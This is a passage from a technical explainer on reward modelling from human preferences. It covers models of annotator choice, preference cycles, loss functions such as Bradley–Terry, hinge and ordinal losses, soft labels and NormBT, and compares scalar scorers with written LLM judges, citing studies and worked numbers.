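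*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox and colleagues, 2022) found that regret described real people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that reward functions learned with it performed better. The paper left tests with deep learning to future work. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with and so much research builds on it. Regret depends on the best achievable outcome from each state, which the learner has to recalculate whenever its estimate of the reward changes. The 2025 paper proposes influencing people so that their choices fit the assumed model.

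The choice between regret and summed reward hardly matters for ordinary chatbot comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that the two give the same predictions if both clips start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions. The choice could matter more for an AI agent whose work a person judges halfway through a long task.

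People also plan badly in systematic ways. With a biased-planner model, researchers specify the planning defect explicitly, then infer which reward would lead someone with that defect to behave as the observed person did. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) catalogues such models, using simulated people who overvalued immediate rewards, overestimated their control over chance events, feared losses more than they valued gains, or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience.

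The team then inferred rewards from these people's behaviour, once with the correct bias and once with the usual assumption of random errors. The tests used 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. Assuming random errors could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess about the reward. In a grid-world example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because her plans don't extend as far as the large one. A learner that assumes random errors concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias did better than one that assumed random errors, even when it had the strength of the bias somewhat wrong.

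Known biases can even make people's preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, while those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted drivers yielded 0.696 nats of information about their preferences, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.004 for the far-sighted ones. But using this information requires an accurate model of the bias, and all the people in the study were simulated.

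Fitting k can partly compensate for a bias. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it improved inference from people who were short-sighted or fixated on intense moments, but not from those who were too optimistic. A similar case for text might be an annotator who consistently favours confident wording, even when the answer is wrong. No positive k describes her well, because her errors all favour confident wording, and collecting more of her choices would only reduce the reward model's uncertainty around the wrong scores.

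### The options a person had in mind

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the learner is wrong about which options a person considered. For example, a shopper might buy an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

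Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and gave the learner various incorrect lists of the routes they could have chosen. In many cases the error didn't change the learner's final behaviour. It did the most damage when the list included the best route, which the person couldn't choose, and left out some routes she could. The average loss from these errors was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included all of the person's real options along with some false ones. In the worst examples, the person picked the least bad of several poor routes, but it was the worst on the learner's list, so the learner inferred that she wanted to walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

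An advantage of explicit comparisons over behavioural data is that the developer knows which options the person was choosing between, at least if she read both responses. When a user copies a chatbot's answer without asking for another, a developer who counts this as a preference has to guess what other answers she thought she could get. She may have assumed that a second attempt would be just as bad.

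### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score can't represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person isn't necessarily confused. Suppose she picks whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and tone, and the three responses rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
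| Tone | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone.

It is uncertain how often real people's preferences form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that human preferences contain cycles but doesn't measure how many. Psychologists have argued about it since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported cycles in people's choices between gambles. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others. They found that many of the results were consistent with people whose rankings have no cycles at any one time but change from one occasion to the next.

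It is hard to find data on how often one person's preferences among chatbot responses form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is partly because of how the usual datasets are collected. Someone who ranks several responses or rates them on a scale can't express a cycle, and in pairwise datasets the same person rarely judges all three pairs in a triple.

Noise also produces apparent cycles. If someone flips a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so 25% of triples look like cycles. If she follows the Bradley–Terry model and the three responses' scores are spaced half a point apart, 21% do, although her underlying preferences are consistent. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models' taste in films, therefore compares the observed share of cycles with the shares expected from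 coin flips and from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. A developer could do the same with people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle from A to B to C is exactly as likely as its reverse, so if someone's cycles consistently run in the same direction, noise alone does not explain them.

The recent direct evidence concerns language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether their choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. It holds for any model in which the probability of a pick rises with the score gap, including Bradley–Terry and the usual form of Thurstone's model. The language models' choices violated it by more than sampling noise could explain, for every combination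 of language model and dataset. This doesn't show that people's choices violate the condition, but it matters to developers who use language models in place of human annotators.

The general preference model can represent cycles because it scores pairs instead of single responses. In its simplest form, each response has two numbers, u and v, and the score for A against B is

s(A, B) = u_A · v_B − v_A · u_B

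This model gives each response two numbers, u and v, and scores a pair of responses as s(A, B) = u_A v_B − v_A u_B. The probability that a person picks A over B is σ(s(A, B)), where σ is the logistic function. Swapping A and B flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities sum to one. If v is 1 for every response, s reduces to u_A − u_B, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If v can vary, the model can also represent cycles. For example, if the points (u, v) for three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, each response beats the next about 70% of the time. Larger versions give each response more pairs of numbers and can represent several cycles at once.

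*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained both kinds of model on cyclic preferences, starting from the same small language model. The general preference model predicted new pairs from the same datasets almost perfectly. The Bradley–Terry model did much worse, because a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The experiment shows that the general preference model can learn cycles where they exist, but not how common they are.

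The extra flexibility complicates the next stage of training. When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the policy has no score to maximise. Raheja and Pochhi describe one solution, which is to look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy. For most developers, this seems like a lot of complexity to add before checking whether their annotators' choices contain more cycles than noise would produce.

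Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate how much cycles in preferences increase the loss of a reward model that gives each response a single score. Their cycles come from averaging people with different tastes, each of whom follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the paper doesn't test whether one person's preferences are circular. But the same arithmetic would apply to one person. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To match these rates, each winner would have to score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser, but the score differences around a cycle must sum to zero. The best single-score model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which adds about 0.057 to the average loss.

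They prove that a reward model's excess loss, the part it could avoid by knowing the true pick rates, is exactly the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from failing to distinguish responses that people do distinguish, and the second is the loss from forcing inconsistent preferences onto one scale. A richer internal representation reduces the first term, but it can increase the second by exposing cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) among responses that a coarser representation treats as alike. They also prove that training the representation and the scores together doesn't reliably balance the two terms. In experiments with synthetic data and with people's judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

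This isn't a good reason to choose a smaller reward model. A representation that keeps everything in a coarser one and adds detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss, since the scores don't have to depend on that detail. If the total loss rose in the experiments, the cause was presumably how the team fitted the scores. Their lower bound also covers only scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the pick rates visible through the representation. The more useful result is that cycles in preferences leave a loss that no single-score model can remove, however large the model is.

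### When a rough model is good enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the responses. For example, a developer who generates 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same result from any set of scores in the same order. If annotators pick the better response more often than not, a reward model fitted with a somewhat wrong noise curve will usually still recover that order from enough comparisons. This is the main defence of the default, and it is a good one for uses that need only the order.

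In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study when a small error in the model of the person causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They first prove that, for any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs very slightly from the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial because this person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

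Their second result is more encouraging. On average over datasets,

squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

where the divergence is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. The bound holds if the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward's parameters change, for both the real person and the assumed model. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more of the same change must not make it attractive again. Halving the divergence then halves the bound.

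The team tested this in simulations and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model got closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell steadily.

This is consistent with the poor results that Chan and colleagues found, because their simulated biases were often large. But it is less reassuring about neural-network reward models, which generally don't satisfy the curvature condition. Hong and colleagues also measure error in the reward's parameters rather than in the behaviour of a policy trained on it, and they note that some environments can amplify small errors in the reward.

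These misspecification studies also provide rather old and indirect evidence. The four by Chan, Freedman, Ghosal, Hong and their respective colleagues date from 2020 to 2022, involved 17 real people in total, and used games or simulated tasks rather than written answers.

The defence fails when the size of the gap matters. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the starting model, a gap of 0.44 gives the better one odds of about 1.6 to 1, while a gap of 2.2 gives it odds of 9 to 1. Mistaking a k of 5 for a k of 1 changes the policy considerably, even though the ranking is right. Gaps also matter when a developer adds scores for different goals or averages them across people. Consistent biases can also put the responses in the wrong order, so the defence can fail even where only the ranking matters.

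Bradley–Terry is a reasonable first model for pairs of complete chatbot responses. To find where it needs changing, a developer can compare predicted and observed pick rates on held-out comparisons, separately for each annotator, topic and level of similarity between the responses. If predictions are too confident for some annotators and not confident enough for others, k or the strength of preference varies between them. If people pick the better of two near-copies much more often than predicted, the noise is correlated. If the errors follow length or confident wording, the cause may be a bias or a quality that people want and the reward model has failed to learn, and pick rates alone can't distinguish the two.

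## Choosing the loss function

Developers who assume the Bradley–Terry model usually minimise the logistic loss that follows from it, but they can train on the same preference data with other losses. Two losses may produce the same ranking of responses but very different gaps between the responses' scores.

### How a loss turns agreement into a score gap

Write g for the score of response A minus the score of response B. If an annotator picks A, four common losses are:

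- logistic: log(1 + e^(−g))
- exponential: e^(−g)
- hinge: max(0, 1 − g)
- squared: (g − 1)²

If the annotator picks B, the same formulas apply with −g in place of g. The hinge loss reaches zero once the picked response leads by 1, and the pair then contributes no gradient. The squared loss has a target gap of +1 if she picks A and −1 if she picks B, so it penalises a gap of 4 even when she picks A.

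Suppose a share t of people prefers A, where t is more than half. The best-fitting gap g minimizes the average loss, which is t times the loss at g plus (1 − t) times the loss at −g. For the exponential loss, setting the slope to zero gives t · e^(−g) = (1 − t) · e^g, so g is half of log(t / (1 − t)). The same step gives log(t / (1 − t)) for the logistic loss and 2t − 1 for the squared loss. The average hinge loss falls until g reaches 1 and then rises, so the best gap is 1 whenever t is less than 1.

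| Loss | Best-fitting gap | If 70% prefer A | If 95% prefer A | Loss if g = 4 and the annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(t / (1 − t)) | 0.85 | 2.94 | 4.0 |
| Exponential | ½ · log(t / (1 − t)) | 0.42 | 1.47 | 54.6 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Squared | 2t − 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 25 |

At least in this idealised case, the logistic and exponential losses differ only in the unit of the scale, so a developer who switches to the exponential loss and halves β gets the same ideal policy. But one careless pick against a confident prediction adds 54.6 to the exponential loss and only 4.0 to the logistic loss, so a few bad labels can dominate training with the exponential loss.

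The table assumes a network that can set the gap for each pair freely. Real networks share their parameters among all pairs, and most datasets contain one label per pair. In practice, t is roughly the share of picks among pairs that the network represents in a similar way. (Developers can also apply most of these losses directly to the policy, without a separate reward model.)

### When a policy trades one gap against another

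Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question. It can guess, or it can admit that it doesn't know. Among annotators, 70% prefer a correct guess to the admission, and 95% prefer the admission to a wrong guess. All four losses rank the correct guess first, the admission second and the wrong guess last.

They don't agree on when the chatbot should guess. If its guess is right with probability p, guessing raises the average score when

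p · (correct answer's lead over the admission) > (1 − p) · (admission's lead over the wrong answer)

With the logistic gaps this becomes p · 0.85 > (1 − p) · 2.94, so a policy that maximises the average score guesses when it has at least a 78% chance of being right. The exponential loss gives the same threshold because it halves both gaps. The squared loss lowers the threshold to 69%, and the hinge loss to 50%. Changing the loss could therefore make a chatbot guess much more often, even though the ranking of the three answers stays the same.

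The reward gaps also determine how far a KL-penalised policy moves from its starting model. With the hinge loss, the policy moves equally far whether 70% or 95% of people prefer a response, while with the logistic loss it moves much further at 95%.

The logistic threshold of 78% isn't necessarily right either. It is right if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, which would mean that 95% agreement reflects a preference gap about three and a half times as large as 70% agreement does. But people can agree almost unanimously about something that hardly matters to them, as Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake showed.

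### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Any scores in the right order lead to the same best response, as in the earlier case of keeping the best of 16. They call this requirement order consistency, meaning that the learned reward gap between two responses must have the same sign as the true gap.

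We observe only noisy labels, not the true gap, so Sun and colleagues assume that annotators label a pair correctly at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of this assumption. From it, Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with enough of the labels must also agree with the true order on most pairs.

The proof provides little assurance for ordinary preference data. It requires the model to reproduce more than 85% of the labels, and its guarantee for a whole dataset also requires annotators to be right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own picks only 68% of the time, which is well short of that.

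If only the order matters, the developer doesn't need to model pairs at all. Sun and colleagues label every picked response 1 and every rejected response 0, then train an ordinary classifier on single responses. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(score of the picked response) − log σ(−score of the rejected response)

The classifier's log-odds then serve as the reward. One advantage is that any off-the-shelf classifier works, including the boosted decision trees that the team tried alongside neural networks.

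The drawback is that the score estimates how often a response beats the particular responses it was compared with. A mediocre response compared only with terrible ones will score higher than a good response compared only with excellent ones. The Bradley–Terry loss takes into account the score of the other response in each pair. Random pairing largely avoids the problem, and Sun and colleagues paired responses at random in their main experiments.

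Those experiments included more than 12,000 runs, which combined six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning) and two Anthropic datasets (helpfulness and harmlessness) with different noise levels, amounts of data, ways of sampling responses and random seeds. An existing reward model replaced the annotators, with random errors that were more common on close pairs. Each new reward model then chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the team scored its choices with a reward model treated as the truth.

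The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and the gap grew as more of the labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They did worse on the noisier data even though their choice model was correct, since the simulated errors followed the logistic formula exactly.

The team also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality and therefore hard to label correctly. Comparing across prompts would also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. But a reward model labeled these comparisons, and people may find it much harder to judge whether a recipe is better than an answer to a tax question.

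These experiments don't test whether the order is enough for training a policy. Choosing the best of 500 responses uses only their order, so any harm from badly sized gaps between scores wouldn't have shown up. Sun and colleagues chose this evaluation partly because training a policy for every run would have taken too much compute.

They also claim that order is enough for contextual bandits, where a learner chooses one action in each situation and receives a reward. That is true if the learner can find the best action in every situation. The chatbot in the example can't, because it doesn't know which answer is correct, so it has to weigh the gain from a right answer against the loss from a wrong one. A classifier is therefore a good candidate for choosing among finished responses, but it is unproven for KL-penalised training.

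### Using the strength of a preference

When annotators record how much better one response is, the developer no longer has to infer the size of a gap from agreement alone. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways of adding this information to the logistic loss. With g now standing for the picked response's lead over the rejected one, they are:

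- margin Bradley–Terry: −log σ(g − m)
- scaled Bradley–Terry: −m · log σ(g)
- soft-label cross-entropy: −t · log σ(g) − (1 − t) · log σ(−g)

In the margin version, m is an extra gap that the model must put between the two scores. For Llama 2, Meta tried values from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". At m = 3, a gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 without the margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

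The scaled version counts a strong preference as several weak ones. If everyone gives a pair the same grade, the factor m multiplies the whole loss and the best-fitting score gap for that pair doesn't change, but the gap does change when grades differ. Suppose 40% of annotators find A much better, with m = 3, and 60% find B slightly better, with m = 1. The weighted votes are 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so A's best-fitting score is higher by log 2, or 0.69, although most people prefer B. This is desirable if all annotators mean the same thing by "much better", but otherwise it is unfair to those who tend to understate their preferences.

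The soft label t can be the share of annotators who picked a response. The loss is then the average logistic loss, and the best-fitting gap is log(t / (1 − t)), as in the table. Some developers assign t by grade, for instance 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest preference to the weakest. These labels correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the developer has chosen the gaps in advance rather than learning them from the data.

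Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these methods comes from a model of how people choose a grade. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns where one grade ends and the next begins. The thresholds divide the scale of possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade. For a gap g between A and B,

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − g) − σ(lower threshold − g)

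and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the grade that the annotator gave.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A's score is 1 higher than B's. The model predicts that 12% of annotators will call A much better, 26% better and 24% slightly better, 20% will call the two tied, and 18% will prefer B to some degree. The loss is 1.35 if an annotator says "A is better" and 4.02 if she says "A is much worse". Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together.

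The team also tested an all-threshold loss, which adds up a logistic penalty for each threshold, so predictions further from the annotator's grade are penalized more. Both losses need a limit on the thresholds, because a model that places every training pair in the right interval can keep lowering its loss by doubling all its scores and thresholds. A penalty on large thresholds prevents this, but it also affects the scale of the scores.

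Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets and evaluated them on two test sets, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The ordinal likelihood with symmetric thresholds scored highest in seven of the twelve combinations of model, training dataset and test set. Its advantage depended heavily on the base model. After training on HelpSteer2, Llama scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the ordinal loss, against 80.2% with the best of the three simpler methods, but Zephyr scored 76.8% with the ordinal loss and 80.7% with soft labels. The plain Bradley–Terry loss was not included in these comparisons.

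Symmetric thresholds usually did better than thresholds that could differ between the two directions. This is expected, because calling A much better than B is the same judgement as calling B much worse than A. If developers show the responses in random order, a real asymmetry could only come from their positions on the screen.

A separate test did include plain Bradley–Terry. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the ordinal loss cut the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average size of an error, meaning how far the worse response outscored the better one, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as a large fall in severity. The drop in the number of errors is convincing, but the drop in their size is hard to interpret, because halving every score would halve the size of each error without correcting any. A fair comparison would divide the size of each model's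 errors by its typical gap between scores.

The learned thresholds did help predict the grades. On a held-out test set of 448 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the team instead fitted thresholds to the gaps from finished models trained with the simpler losses, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. However, the ordinal model had scored about 55% and 85% on validation data, so it predicted preference strength less accurately on new data than those figures suggested.

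### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Regression on ratings is the simplest way to model how much people prefer one option to another. The loss is (score − rating)², so the best-fitting score for each option is its average rating. If everyone rates A as 4 and B as 3, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 1. With the logistic loss, there is no finite best gap when everyone picks A over B.

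Comparing regression with Bradley–Terry is difficult because most datasets contain either ratings or picks. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each response, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each kind of label and tested the resulting models on RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons.

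| Training loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Scaled Bradley–Terry and regression differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the labels matters more than the form of the labels. Running the two kinds of training in sequence did better than either alone, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised the score to 94.1. These results were state of the art in October 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

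The gain from combining the two losses may come from the extra labels. Ratings on a five-point scale miss small differences. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. The combined model was trained on both the ratings and the preferences, whereas each of the others was trained on only one.

The choice between the two also affects how a developer can use the scores. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. Scores from the final combined model, which have no fixed zero, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering training data by a fixed cut-off.

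*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a fixed rating scale while training on people's picks between two responses. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the response's final score is the average rating weighted by these probabilities. The predicted chance that a person picks A over B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance when the person picked A. Suppose A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 otherwise, while B gets a 6 or a 5 with equal probability. A 7 for A always exceeds B's rating, and a 6 does so half the time, so the model predicts that 80% of people pick A.

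When the team replaced this loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model, results fell by 1.1–2.1% across the benchmarks. The new loss had a smaller advantage over a Bradley–Terry loss that also used preference strength. On a test of role-play responses, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with plain Bradley–Terry, 67.9 with a margin added and 68.1 with the new loss.

A fixed scale doesn't by itself make the average ratings meaningful. If A gets a 7 with probability 0.7 and a 1 otherwise, and B always gets a 6, the model correctly predicts that 70% of people pick A. But A's average rating is 5.2, so its final score is lower than B's. A trained network may rarely produce ratings this lopsided, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

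The paper's remedy is to label responses as good, normal or bad and train the model to concentrate its ratings in the matching third of the scale. This raised the role-play score to 70.2, a larger gain than switching the loss had produced over the margin version. On general benchmarks, the labels raised some scores and lowered others. The paper suggests these results were mixed because an AI system had produced most of those labels, with only light manual correction.

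### Why equally wrong pairs get unequal updates

The best-fitting gap describes where training should end up, but some pairs move the model more than others along the way. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under the Bradley–Terry loss, pairs have a stronger effect when the network represents their two responses very differently.

Just before a reward model outputs a score, it holds a list of numbers that represents the response. Call these lists h_A and h_B. If the annotator picks A, the size of the update to the final layer is

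(1 − σ(g)) · ‖h_A − h_B‖

where the second factor is the distance between the two lists. The first factor measures how wrong the prediction was, as it should. The second has nothing to do with the error. If two pairs have the same gap but one pair's representations are ten times further apart, that pair changes the final layer ten times as much. Under a smoothness assumption, the distance also limits the size of the updates to the rest of the network.

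This gives pairs with subtle but decisive differences smaller updates. A refusal and a full answer to a dangerous request are far apart in the network's representation, while two programs that differ by one bug are close together. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the updates still grew with the distance between the responses. Pairs from RewardBench's reasoning category had the smallest distances and the smallest updates.

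NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's distance. In four combinations of base model and training data, it raised average RewardBench scores by 1.2–1.7 points over plain Bradley–Terry. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where scores rose by 3–8 points. NormBT also chose better responses in a best-of-N test with up to 402 candidates, although the judge was another reward model.

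In the two combinations where the team tested other variants, adding a margin lowered both scores by about 1 point. Scaling raised one score slightly and lowered the other slightly. Label smoothing, which replaces every target of 1 with the same slightly lower number, lowered both.

NormBT's weakness is that two responses can also be close together because they are about equally good. Annotators' choices between them are then mostly noise, and NormBT gives that noise more weight. Xie and colleagues motivate the method with well-curated data, where one of two close responses often contains a clear mistake. The method seems better suited to code and mathematics than to comparing two similar birthday poems.

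### Equal accuracy, different scores

All these comparisons rely mainly on how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (September 2026) show how much this measure can miss. They trained 60 reward models with five objectives: plain Bradley–Terry, NormBT, one that discourages extreme scores, one that adapts the margin to each pair, and one that trains the model to recognise which prompt a response belongs to.

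For each objective, they used ordinary hard labels and three versions of soft labels. In the matched version, an auxiliary model estimated how clear each preference was, which gave targets between 0.905 and 0.995. The uniform version replaced each target with the average for its data source. The shuffled version kept the matched targets but assigned them to the wrong pairs.

Every soft-label version came within about 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of the hard-label model with the same objective, and the confidence intervals all stayed within one point. But with plain Bradley–Terry, the average score gap was 90% of the hard-label gap with matched targets, 83% with uniform targets and 82% with shuffled targets. Among the soft-label versions, matched targets gave the largest gaps under all five objectives.

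Part of this follows from the logistic formula. Targets of 0.91 and 0.99 have best-fitting gaps of 2.31 and 4.60, which average 3.45, while two targets of 0.95 each have a gap of 2.94. Making targets uniform therefore shrinks the average gap even when the average target stays the same. The formula doesn't explain the effect of shuffling, because shuffling leaves the set of targets unchanged. That effect must arise because the pairs share a network, so it matters which pair receives which target.

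The models also differed in how sensitive their scores were to edits that changed a response's length or sentiment, or added words of agreement or disagreement. Uniform targets made scores less sensitive to these edits than matched targets did under plain Bradley–Terry and the adaptive-margin objective, but more sensitive under NormBT. A developer therefore can't assume that a smoothing method will have the same effect with a different loss.

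A reward model that reacts less to edits isn't necessarily better, because shrinking all its scores also shrinks its response to every edit. Lin and colleagues checked for this by scaling down the hard-label model until its average gap matched that of the model it was compared with. They did this for both plain Bradley–Terry and the adaptive-margin objective, and only uniform targets with adaptive margins clearly reduced the reactions further on both sets of edits. In the other cases, most of the apparent robustness could have come from rescaling the scores, which a developer can do more easily by raising β.

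The study used a small language model and a narrow range of targets, and it didn't train any policies, so it can't show which of these reward models would produce the best chatbot. But it shows that developers need to check the gaps and reactions to edits as well as accuracy.

### Matching the loss to the data

When each pair has one label that records only which response was preferred, the logistic loss is a sensible default if a policy will train on the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, and a developer can check these predictions on held-out comparisons. If the reward model will only choose among finished responses, a classifier is worth trying, provided the responses were paired at random. NormBT is worth adding when the dataset has many near-identical pairs with reliable labels.

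If picks are graded, the loss should use the grades, but the evidence doesn't show which loss is best. Margins performed as well as plain Bradley–Terry in Wang and colleagues' experiment and worse in Xie and colleagues'. Scaling is an easy first step. Learned thresholds take more work, but the developer doesn't have to choose the gaps by hand, and they are the best-supported option for predicting the grades themselves. If the data includes a code for each annotator, a developer could also fit separate thresholds for each person while using the same scores for everyone, which would allow for people who rarely say "much better".

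When a pair has several labels, the share of annotators who picked each response is a natural soft label. With few annotators, this label can be too extreme. If all three annotators pick A, the raw share is 1 and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Adding one imaginary vote for each side lowers the share to 4 out of 5 and the gap to 1.39. Each pair should keep its own share, because replacing it with an average or a shuffled value shrank the gaps in Lin and colleagues' study.

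Ratings suit regression, especially if the developer needs a fixed cut-off for quality. Subtracting each annotator's average rating first can correct for strict and lenient raters, as long as they rated similar responses. An ordinal loss is an option when the steps of the scale are uneven, for example if a 4 is much harder to earn than a 3. A developer who has both ratings and comparisons can train on the ratings first, as Wang and colleagues did.

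The exponential and squared losses are poor choices for noisy labels because they give a few bad picks too much influence. The logistic loss is less sensitive to bad picks but still underestimates large gaps. If annotators flip 10% of their picks at random, a pair with 95% true agreement appears to have 86%, and its fitted gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. For a pair with 70% agreement, the gap falls only from 0.85 to 0.66. Christiano and colleagues correct for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which also caps the penalty for any single pick at about 3. But the assumed error rate has to match the real one. Under their assumption, the fitted gap for a pair with 95% genuine agreement becomes infinite. The correction also doesn't remove consistent biases, such as a taste for longer answers.

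## Choosing the form of the reward model

The usual reward model is a scorer, a network that takes a response and outputs one number. A developer can instead train a language model as a judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can also skip the separate model and train the policy directly on the preferences.

| Form | Cost | What a developer can inspect | How it generalises |
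|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | One pass through the network per response | A number, and how edits to the response change it | Well for its size, but larger models add little |
| Written judge | Often hundreds of words of reasoning per verdict | The reasoning, which can be wrong when the verdict is right | Poorly when small, much better when large |
| Direct fitting | No reward model, and no new responses during training | A score implied by the finished policy | Depends heavily on which responses the dataset contains |

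### Scorers and written judges

A scorer can choose the best of 16 responses by scoring each one once. A judge that compares two responses at a time needs 15 comparisons for a knockout tournament, or 120 to compare every pair, and it generates reasoning for each comparison. Some judges rate one response at a time, so they don't need comparisons, but they still generate reasoning for each response.

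A scorer gives no reasons, so if it ranks a bad answer first, the developer has to edit the answer and watch how the score changes to find out why. A judge's reasoning can show the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the better answer, but it wrote that both were factually correct and praised the winner's structure. The human annotator had picked the same answer because the other one contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

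The same paper compares scorers and judges on seven test sets. The best 8-billion-parameter scorer averaged 68.7%, while two 7-billion-parameter judges from other teams averaged 57.6% and 59.0%. The 32-billion-parameter versions of those judges averaged 70.4% and 70.1%, close to the 71.8% of a 70-billion-parameter scorer. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges benefit more from size than scorers do. This is plausible, but the models also differed in their training data and the language models they were built from, so the form of the reward model may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5, used as a judge without special training, had the highest average, 74.6%.

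### Training a judge on preference pairs

Most preference datasets record which response an annotator picked but contain no reasoning for a judge to imitate, so developers tend to train the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge reads two responses, writes its reasoning and names a winner. It gets a reward of 1 if the winner matches the annotator's pick and 0 if not.

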